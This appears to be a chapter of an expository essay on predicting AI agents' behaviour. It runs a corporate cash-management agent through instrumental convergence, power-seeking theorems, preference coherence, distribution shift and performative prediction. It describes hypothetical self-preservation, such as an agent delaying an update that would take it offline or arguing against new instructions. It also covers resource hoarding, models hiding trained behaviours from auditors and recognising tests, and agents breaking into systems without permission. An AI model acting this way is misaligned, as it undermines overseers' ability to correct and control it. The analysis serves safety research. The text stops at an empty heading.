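Bostrom thought people could still predict what superintelligent systems would do. They might know what goal the designers intended and have reason to think the designers succeeded in building it in. If engineers copied a system from a human brain, it might keep that person's motives. (People can also infer an agent's choices from its past conduct, though this raises its own problems.) If none of these methods worked, they could look for actions that make sense whatever the goal is.

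### Steps that serve many goals

Money is useful whether a person wants to build a hospital or buy a yacht. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom considers the word misleading. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, which they file because not filing causes trouble for most of their plans.

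His own version, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five such aims, and each has a modest counterpart in the cash agent's work.

| Intermediate aim | Why it helps with many goals | What it could look like in the cash agent |
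|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent can do more for a future goal if it is still running | It delays an update that would take it offline before payday |
| Keeping its present goal | An agent with a new goal will stop working for the old one | It argues against new instructions |
| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | It asks for a costlier data feed |
| Better technology | The same effort achieves more | It asks for faster payment software |
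| More resources | Most plans need them | It keeps a larger reserve than the company needs |

If Bostrom is right, capability does predict some behaviour, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that these steps would help. Even an agent with a modest goal might use more resources than the goal requires. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each count makes it slightly more certain and it has no other use for the resources. A cash agent told only to have enough for Friday's wages could keep adding to its reserve for the same reason. An instruction that counts lost interest as a cost would give it a reason to stop.

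Bostrom qualifies the thesis in ways that matter for markets. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need to become more intelligent. An agent might deliberately change its goal so that partners can trust it to keep a bargain. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile, particularly if equally powerful competitors already hold them. His clearest examples concern a single superintelligence without serious rivals, whereas agents in a market compete with one another. He acknowledges that competition between superintelligent agents raises strategic questions that nobody fully understands.

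He also denies that shared aims make behaviour easy to predict, because an intelligent agent may pursue them in ways nobody else has thought of.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The phrase "a wide range of goals" is too vague to prove anything about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes it more precise by modelling an agent that perfectly follows a randomly generated set of preferences. An aim is convergent if this agent would be likely to choose it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) had already proved theorems about what most goals favour.

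They work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. A process has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields the most total reward. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later rewards get.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

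POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the total reward from an optimal policy that starts in s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. E means the average over many possible sets of rewards. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent will spend the rest of time in one of four states. It can let somebody switch it off, or it can stay on and choose between A, B and C. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about the long run (γ = 1). Being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

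There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four states, and being off gets the top reward in only six of them. In the other 18, an optimal agent avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. They use a related theorem to show that in the video game Pac-Man, most ways of rewarding the states make it optimal not to die immediately, because death leads to a single final state and staying alive leads to thousands of others.

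These results assume that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite environment that it can observe fully. The theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that maximises only its next reward has no particular reason to prefer the action that leaves more options open. A cash agent that the company judges only on each day's interest may therefore have less reason to protect its future options than one judged on the whole year.

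Having more power is not always the best choice either. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the higher-power state is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

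Later work relaxed the requirement of perfect play. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems to many decision procedures that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a setting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise their training reward. But trained systems may not optimise that reward. A cash agent rewarded for certain answers, for example, may learn a set of habits that earned reward in training, with no tendency to look for new ways of earning it.

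### From what would help to what an agent does

Even if more resources would help the cash agent, it may not try to get them. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates what would serve an agent's goals with what the agent will do. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar objection, that accounts of convergence tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal. If an agent has several goals, a step that helps with one may damage another.

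Thorstad mainly disputes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that this would require agents to pursue an extreme amount of power and disregard the harm, not just pursue some power. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show that agents would do this, because "power" in those theorems means the ability to achieve goals of any kind, which even an agent that wants to save whales will seek.

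He also doubts that counting rearrangements is a good way to forecast what an agent will want. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the two values would produce a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. In the four-state example, the six orderings that favour being off are a quarter of the total. If training made each of those six nine times as likely as each of the others, the agent would accept shutdown 75% of the time. The theorem would still be true, but it would be a poor guide to the agents that developers produce.

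Thorstad also argues against the counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does nothing harmful. If the off state in the example became ten dream states, one of them would get the highest reward in 10 out of 13 cases, so most goals would favour going to Dreamland. Developers could then make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. A defender of the theorems might reply that a sensible agent would see that the dream states are similar and value them similarly. But then the number of states is a bad guide to what agents will do, which also undermines the original conclusion about shutdown.

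The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he concludes that random desires bias agents towards certain choices without guaranteeing them, and that these biases depend on how one specifies the random selection. Thorstad reports that Gallow also says removing humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

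Gallow's analysis also gives defenders of convergence some support, since he still finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices later. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but suspect that a reward which doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Designers also don't always get the goal they want. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to value collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He replies that such examples involve very simple systems and come nowhere near catastrophe.

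Even the weaker claim matters to the treasurer, because a cash agent could keep £3 million in reserve when the company needs £2 million without wanting to take over the world. Thorstad's objections mostly don't rule out such mild tendencies, and Gallow's results give some reason to expect them. Neither shows how large the tendency would be in a particular agent. *The Veto Variable*, which defends a version of convergence, also treats its magnitude as an open question.

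### Whether abler systems have consistent preferences

Even if ability doesn't determine an agent's goal, it might make the agent pursue that goal more consistently. People could then learn the goal once and rely on it afterwards. Economists have two basic tests of consistent preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When the preferences over a list of outcomes pass both tests, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

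Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent has a reason to pass such tests, because failing them can cost it money. Suppose the cash agent prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £100 for any swap it likes. If it starts with A, a broker can swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, collecting £100 each time. The agent again holds A but is £300 poorer. Inconsistent beliefs can also cost it money. An agent that gives a 60% chance to the fund paying tomorrow and a 60% chance to it not paying would pay 60p for a bet on each outcome that returns £1 if it wins. It would spend £1.20 and receive exactly £1.

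Omohundro expected systems that improve themselves to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Bostrom is less sure. He points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet, and that correcting those beliefs takes effort. This argument is weaker for agents that trade, since other traders make money by looking for these mistakes. But the company could allow only one transfer a day, which would slow the losses but leave the agent's preferences just as circular.

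Passing these tests doesn't reveal which goal an agent has. A cash agent that always puts wages first and one that always puts interest first are equally hard to exploit in this way. An agent that enjoyed switching funds for its own sake might accept the broker's three swaps without being inconsistent. An observer who saw only the trades couldn't tell it apart from the confused agent.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether larger language models have more coherent preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

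They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x's average utility is one unit higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the system should choose x about 84% of the time. When this formula fits a system's choices well, a single ranking accounts for most of them.

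It fitted larger models better. They expressed stronger preferences, stayed more consistent when the wording changed, and had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circle. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce circles 25% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and report cases in which a model valued itself above humans. Their results are strong evidence that larger models answer simple questions consistently, but weaker evidence about how models act, because the answers had no consequences. A cash agent could consistently rank paying wages above earning interest and still fail to apply that ranking when it reads a forty-page notice from the fund.

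### Steady errors and erratic errors

Longer tasks may give a less orderly picture. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. Statisticians have a way to separate the two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

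Suppose the right reserve is £2 million and three cash agents face the same morning many times. Errors are in millions of pounds, squared.

| Agent | Reserve it chooses | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | £3 million every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Erratic | £1 million or £3 million, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | £3 million in 80% of runs, £1 million in 20% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |

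All three agents would get the same accuracy score, but the treasurer could predict the steady agent perfectly after seeing it a few times. Subtracting £1 million from the steady agent's answer would correct it, but would double the erratic agent's error. Averaging four independent runs would cut the erratic agent's error to 0.25, but would not reduce the steady agent's.

Hägele and colleagues ran each model at least 30 times on each question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which come in different sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice exams, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. For software, they compared which tests the repair passed on each run.

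The clearest result is that, in every setting, models made less consistent errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer runs were clearly more erratic, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

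Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more erratic on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

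Larger models can be more reliable even if their errors are more erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.40, and a large one has 0.10 and 0.20. The large model's total error is 0.30 instead of 0.80, and its answers vary less, but variance makes up 67% of its error instead of 50%. METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview completes half of tasks lasting at least 16 hours is compatible with these findings, because an agent can become consistent enough to finish much longer tasks while its remaining failures become harder to predict.

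Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it through a long series of steps. In a separate survey of various humans, animals, organisations and AI models, people judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent, but these are impressions, so the experiments deserve more weight.

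A larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Combining several answers from o4-mini reduced its variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. The company could likewise combine ten recommendations from the cash agent before making a transfer. It couldn't do the same for a month of trading, because the agent can't go back and redo trades it has already made.

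Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In an example relevant to the argument about shutdown, they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about its own disconnection, and it answered differently almost every time. If the answers reflected what it would do, a strong convergent tendency to protect itself should have made them more consistent.

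The researchers point out an important exception to this prediction. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. If a company rewards its cash agent for earning interest when it wants safety, a better agent will pursue interest more reliably, and bias from the wrong objective could dominate as other errors shrink. The researchers' main measurements also don't cover open-ended goals, because such goals have no agreed answer from which to calculate bias. Variable answers don't always mean that a system lacks a goal, either. A chess program that varies its openings may still win every game, so its measured consistency depends on whether the tester scores the moves or the outcome.

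*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things, though they seem to disagree about whether more capable systems are more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers to short questions, while Hägele and colleagues found the most erratic errors after long reasoning on hard problems. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. The treasurer's cash agent could therefore rank safety above interest every time it is asked, yet after an hour of working through the fund's accounts, leave the money in the fund on one run and withdraw it on the next.

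## Predicting choices in conditions not seen before

Suppose the treasurer gets past both of these problems. The cash agent has the same goals as the company, which are to have Friday's wages ready and otherwise earn interest, and it always makes the same choice in the same conditions. The treasurer also has three years of records covering hundreds of ordinary days, so it is easy to predict what the agent will do on another ordinary day. But when a large borrower misses a payment, the agent's choice depends on what it expects to happen if it holds and if it withdraws, and the treasurer may not be able to tell what it expects from the records of three calm years.

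A "distribution shift" is a difference between the conditions in which people trained or observed a system and those in which they use it. The shift may be small, as when the fund changes the layout of its notices, or large, as when it faces a kind of crisis it has never had before. Moving an agent from a test into real use is also a shift, and some systems can recognise when they are being tested.

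Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour after conditions change, using only a record of its past choices and their results. Their main assumptions, which favour the observer, are that the agent is competent, that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and that the record is so long that chance plays no part in it.

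### World models and grounding

An agent's world model is a set of cause-and-effect rules that accounts for its choices. Bellot and colleagues write it as a structural causal model, in which a rule sets each variable from other variables and some hidden factors. Replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value, which is called an intervention, shows what would happen if somebody fixed that variable. The agent only has to choose as if it believed these rules and wanted the highest expected success. It doesn't need to contain anything that looks like them.

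An agent is "grounded" in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows each of its choices there. In the conditions it has learned from, a grounded cash agent is right about how often the company runs short after holding and after withdrawing, but it could still be wrong about why the company runs short.

Many world models usually fit the same record. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable under a shift if the observer can rule out at least one choice, whichever of those models the agent has, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that can only hold or withdraw.

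### Two models that fit the same record

Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody can see a patient's type. The record contains only each patient's blood pressure, treatment and result. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high level. The table gives the result of treatment A and then treatment B for each type.

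| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug (both models) | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | ill, well | ill, well | ill, well |
| 2 | Low | ill, well | ill, ill | well, ill |
| 3 | Low | well, ill | ill, well | well, ill |
| 4 | High | well, well | well, well | well, well |
| 5 | Low | ill, ill | ill, well | well, ill |
| Share who get well | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

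Without the drug, the two models make the same predictions about every patient, and an AI with either model prefers B, so watching it for longer would never show which model it has. With the drug, an AI with model 1 still chooses B, but an AI with model 2 switches to A. The models' predictions then differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes.

The cash agent could be in the same position. Suppose the fund's cash has usually run low when its managers had made bad loans, and the company lost money if it held on those days. One agent might treat low cash as a symptom of bad loans, and another as the cause of the losses. The two agents would make the same choices for years. If a technical failure at the fund's bank then drained its cash while its loans were sound, the first agent would hold and the second would withdraw.

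### When a record rules out a choice

The table also suggests how much a record can limit what a grounded agent believes about the effects of imposing a condition z. Imposing z changes nothing in cases where z was present anyway, so the agent's model has to match the record in those cases. The agent could believe anything about the other cases.

Write P_d(success, z) for the share of cases under choice d in which z was present and d succeeded. With z imposed, the agent must expect d to succeed at least that often. It can expect another choice, d\*, to succeed at most 1 − P_d\*(failure, z) of the time. The observer can rule out d\* if the worst case for d is better than the best case for d\*, which means that

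P_d(success, z) + P_d\*(failure, z) > 1

This is Bellot and colleagues' first theorem for a yes-or-no result when the observer has no further information about the situation. They prove that the condition is exact. If no alternative d satisfies it, some world model fits the record and makes d\* the better choice.

For the medical AI, B succeeded with high blood pressure in 40% of cases and A failed with it in 20%. The sum is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. The sum for ruling out B is only 0.2.

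Now suppose the fund was under stress on 2% of past days, whichever choice the agent made. Each probability is then at most 0.02 and their sum is at most 0.04, so the treasurer can't rule out either holding or withdrawing. A longer record with the same share of stressed days wouldn't help.

Two percent of three years of working days is about 15 days. If withdrawing worked better on most of them, the treasurer has good evidence about the next stressful day, provided the stress comes about in the same way. The theorem applies when something new causes the stress, as the drug does in the medical example, because the agent may then expect different results. The record also has to include both choices. If the agent held every time, the treasurer has no evidence of what withdrawing would have done.

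The condition is easier to meet when z is common. Suppose 90% of past days were calm, and the government now guarantees the fund, which makes every day calm. On 80% of the days when the agent held, the fund was calm and holding worked. On 70% of the days when it withdrew, the fund was calm and withdrawing was a mistake that cost the company interest. These two shares sum to 1.5, so the treasurer can rule out withdrawing. Whatever the agent believes about the other days, it must expect holding to work at least 80% of the time and withdrawing to work at most 30% of the time.

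Neither term in the sum can exceed the share of cases in which z was present. If z was equally common under both choices, the sum can exceed 1 only if z was present more than half the time. A guarantee based on the record alone is therefore possible only for conditions that were present in most of the recorded cases.

### What narrows the range

The treasurer can predict least when the agent learns that something has changed but not how, as it might from an announcement that the fund is "under review". Bellot and colleagues prove that no observer can then rule out any choice, however long the record is. The agent could believe that the change makes holding certain to succeed and withdrawing certain to fail, or the reverse.

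They measure how much an observer knows by the "preference gap", the difference between the success the agent expects from one choice and from another. It runs from −1 to 1. The observer can rule out A if the gap in favour of B is above zero in every model that fits. The table gives the lowest possible gaps for several versions of the medical example.

| Situation | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
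|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure at high | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The patients are older and 90% have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The third row concerns an AI that has learned to pursue something related to the real goal. Bellot and colleagues assume that when a patient really is healthy, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. Without a known link between the two, both gaps would fall to −1. A treasurer who suspects the cash agent is really pursuing high account balances would also need to know how often high balances coincide with wages being paid on time.

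Records from several environments can be much more useful. Suppose the treasurer fears a morning when the fund is low on cash and bank payments are delayed, a combination that has occurred on only 1% of days. The agent's developers also trained it in a simulation where they kept the fund's cash low and payments were delayed on 70% of days. If withdrawing succeeded despite delays on 60% of the simulated days and holding failed amid delays on 50%, the sum is 1.1 and the treasurer can rule out holding. These numbers are invented, and the argument works only if the simulated fund behaves as the real one would and the agent has learned its behaviour correctly. Still, the argument gives developers a reason to impose rare conditions on an agent in training instead of waiting for them to occur.

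Knowledge of causes also helps. If the quality of the fund's loans fully explains the association between low cash and losses, then among days with loans of similar quality, those when cash happened to be low are evidence of what would happen if somebody made it low. Bellot and colleagues show that such knowledge gives strictly tighter bounds, provided that the agent has it too.

### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

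The bounds allow for every world model that fits the record, however odd, without assigning probabilities to the models. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation. A treasurer doesn't usually need a proof. If nine out of ten plausible models would make the agent withdraw, a forecast of 90% would be useful. But someone has to decide which models are plausible, and they can't use the record to do so because all the models fit it. The bounds are therefore more useful to someone who has to guarantee what an agent won't do, such as a regulator, than to someone who only needs to know what it will probably do.

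An agent's skill might be better evidence about its world model than its ordinary conduct is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. A tester repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve. Its choices show which goal it has the better chance of achieving, and from many such choices the tester can calculate the probability P that an action has a given effect. The error in that calculation is at most

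√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the error is at most 0.10 for an event with a 50% chance. For an event with a 2% chance, it is at most 0.029, which is larger than the probability, so an agent could meet this standard of skill while treating a 2% risk of trouble at the fund as zero or as almost 5%.

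The proof also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can perform perfectly without learning anything about how its environment works, so a cash agent that is good only at today's decision may have no world model to recover. They also point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent that knows that low cash and bad loans go together can pursue many goals in a familiar market without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know the cause when somebody interferes with one of them, which is the difficulty in the medical example.

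*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, though a tester can recover only a less accurate model from them. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of even competence. They prove that an imperfect agent that follows fixed rules based on its current situation will fall far short of the best possible on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one cause and effect at a time. With n = 50 and δ = 0.04 on the goals that test a particular effect, their bound on the error is about 0.02 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.012 for one with a 2% chance.

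That is a considerable improvement, but their procedure needs the true probability so that the tester can check the agent's implied estimate. A company can measure how often its bank transfers go through, but nobody knows the true chance that a fund will stop paying after a kind of shock it has never had. Lu and colleagues also show that outside the certified pieces, the model a tester builds from the agent's behaviour will differ from reality.

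Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to an observer who sees only a system's behavior, but developers can also examine its internals. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether doing so helps predict behavior after conditions change. In one of their tasks, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters judges whether a price lies between two others. Writing the prices in lira instead of dollars cut its accuracy from 96% to 91%.

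To predict which answers would be wrong, Huang and colleagues first located the part of the model's internal state that holds the result of the comparison. They then copied that part from a new question into questions the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as they should. On the lira questions, this method gave a right answer a better score than a wrong one 86% of the time, against 63% for the model's own confidence. In eight of ten shifts, it was the best of the methods they compared.

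This is good evidence that internal information can stay useful after a change that makes confidence unreliable. The changes were mild, though, such as typing errors and translations, and the method predicts whether an answer is correct, not which option a model will choose. Huang and colleagues also had to know in advance how the model solves the task. On a general-knowledge exam where they knew little about how it does so, the method did only slightly better than confidence when they added distracting text. To use this approach on the cash agent, a company would first need to find the mechanism behind the agent's decision to leave a fund.

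Reading a model's internal state doesn't always reveal more than questioning it well. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator different tools for finding behaviours that models had been trained to hide, such as flattery and self-promotion. Tools that read the model's internal state raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained in one way, but made little difference on models trained in another. The best tools that only questioned the model did better than any of the tools that read its internal state.

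### Why people stop behaving as the record shows

Bellot and colleagues use causal models without loops, and warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important. Feedback is common in markets, where using an agent or a forecast can itself change market conditions, even if nothing outside changes.

Economists call one version of this the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a government can't safely use past behaviour to forecast the effects of a new policy, because that behaviour depended partly on people expecting the old policy to continue. Suppose a fund manager finds that companies hardly ever withdraw their money when the fund's cash falls from £30 million to £20 million, and so decides to keep only £20 million from now on to earn more interest. The companies stayed because they expected the cash to recover. Once they learn that it won't, some may withdraw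 their money.

The size of the change matters. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers a central bank that departs from its usual rule to keep interest rates on a chosen path. People would notice that the surprises differed systematically from the usual ones, and would change their beliefs about future policy. If surprises are normally upward half the time, the chance of three upward surprises in a row is 1 in 8, but the chance of twelve in a row is 1 in 4,096. The economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that a modest change might therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and that forecasts based on old behaviour would stay usable until people noticed.

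It is hard to know how long that defence lasts for AI agents. An agent that analyses the fund's figures every day could detect the manager's new policy much sooner than a busy treasurer, but one with a fixed trigger in its instructions might not respond until someone rewrites them.

Testing a policy on simulated agents is one possible answer. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates an economy in which language models play people with different characteristics and another model sets the tax rates. It claims that letting the simulated people vote periodically for a new planner mitigates the Lucas critique, because the rules then change along with the economy. Such a simulation allows for reactions that a table of past behaviour leaves out. But these reactions come from language models trained on old text, so relying on them for an unfamiliar policy means trusting how the models behave in conditions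 that differ from their training data. The simulation still needs to be checked against what real people or deployed agents do.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Announcing a forecast can alter behaviour even if no policy changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that considers an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, describes this as a distribution shift in response to deployment.

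The usual remedy for a shift is to collect new data and refit the model, but the refitted model causes another shift. Suppose a fund publishes a forecast, θ, of tomorrow's withdrawals in millions of pounds, and investors' agents read it. Withdrawals average

10 + εθ

where ε measures how strongly the agents respond. Each time, the fund replaces its forecast with the average that it has just observed.

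| Forecast | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 refit | 15 | 22 |
| After 2 refits | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| After 3 refits | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| After 4 refits | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | No limit |

With ε = 0.5, the forecast settles at £20 million. Withdrawals then average £20 million, so the forecast is accurate, but half of those withdrawals happen only because the fund published it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable" because refitting it to the data it produces gives the same model. With ε = 1.2, each refit raises the forecast further, and in a real fund this would end in a run.

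Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for refitting to settle:

ε < γ/β

In the general case, ε is the largest shift in the data that a one-unit change in the model can cause. The other two numbers describe the penalty for errors. γ is its minimum curvature, so a larger γ means the data pin down the best model more firmly. β limits how fast the penalty's slope can change as the model or data change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the first column of numbers, the distance from 20 halves each time.

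If ε is too large, or the penalty lacks either property, refitting may never settle. Suppose the fund forecasts the chance of a cash shortage and raises extra cash whenever the forecast is 50% or more. The extra cash prevents the shortage, so the fund refits the forecast to 0%. With any forecast below 50%, the fund raises no extra cash and the shortage occurs, so it refits the forecast to 100% and the cycle repeats.

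According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo later proved that many common methods of continual learning reach a stable mixture of models even in such cases, however strongly people react. In the shortage example, the fund could switch randomly between forecasts just above and just below 50%, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on the data that this mixture produces. But stability doesn't make the forecasts useful, and Farina and Perdomo's method requires the forecaster to deploy many models along the way, each of which would be an experiment on real investors.

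Perdomo and colleagues' condition also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Markets may violate this assumption. Lucas's argument is a reason to think so, because investors who have seen one forecast come true may respond more strongly to the next. An ε of 0.5 could rise above 1 without any change to the forecasting model.

A forecaster may also have a reason to influence the outcome. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the chance of an event depends slightly on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 62.5% is exactly right, since it produces a chance of 62.5%. But a forecast of 66.7% produces a chance of 63.3% and has a slightly lower average squared error. The higher forecast is wrong by more than three points, but it also makes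 the event more predictable, which reduces the average squared error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

A language model trained to predict past text gets no direct reward for choosing predictions that help make themselves come true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways this tendency might still arise. A model might choose among predictions by the score it expects for each, or firms might keep only the models whose forecasts came true, without asking why they did. This argument about incentives doesn't show how often real systems would behave this way. The second route seems quite plausible in finance, where clients prefer advisers with a good record.

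Financial models have changed markets before. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes a study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo of the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Traders who used the formula moved market prices closer to the prices it gave. One company's cash agent is unlikely to have that effect, but a supplier whose model advises hundreds of companies could. Researchers call a firm's ability to steer people through its predictions "performative power", and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with a lot of this power can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for the firm.

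A trial with a few customers may not reveal any of this. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well predictions generalise from a sample when both the sample and the wider population react to them. In the worst case, the sample's reaction makes the predictions come true while the population's reaction makes them false. Suppose a supplier tries out a forecasting agent with ten companies. The agent forecasts that money will leave a fund, and all ten follow its advice to withdraw, so the forecast is correct for them. Other investors might see the higher interest rate the fund now offers and move their money in. Rodemann and colleagues find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, so the supplier would learn least about the wider market from the trial in which its advice had the most influence.

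## Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

A treasurer who has seen the cash agent work only in calm years could test it before the next crisis. The easiest test is to describe a failing fund and ask the agent what it would do. Staging the failure with false accounts and invented news takes more work, but lets the treasurer watch what the agent does. AI developers use both methods before they release a model. In 2026 some of their agents broke into real systems without permission, so people can now compare test results with some of what agents did in use.

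### Asking a model what it would do

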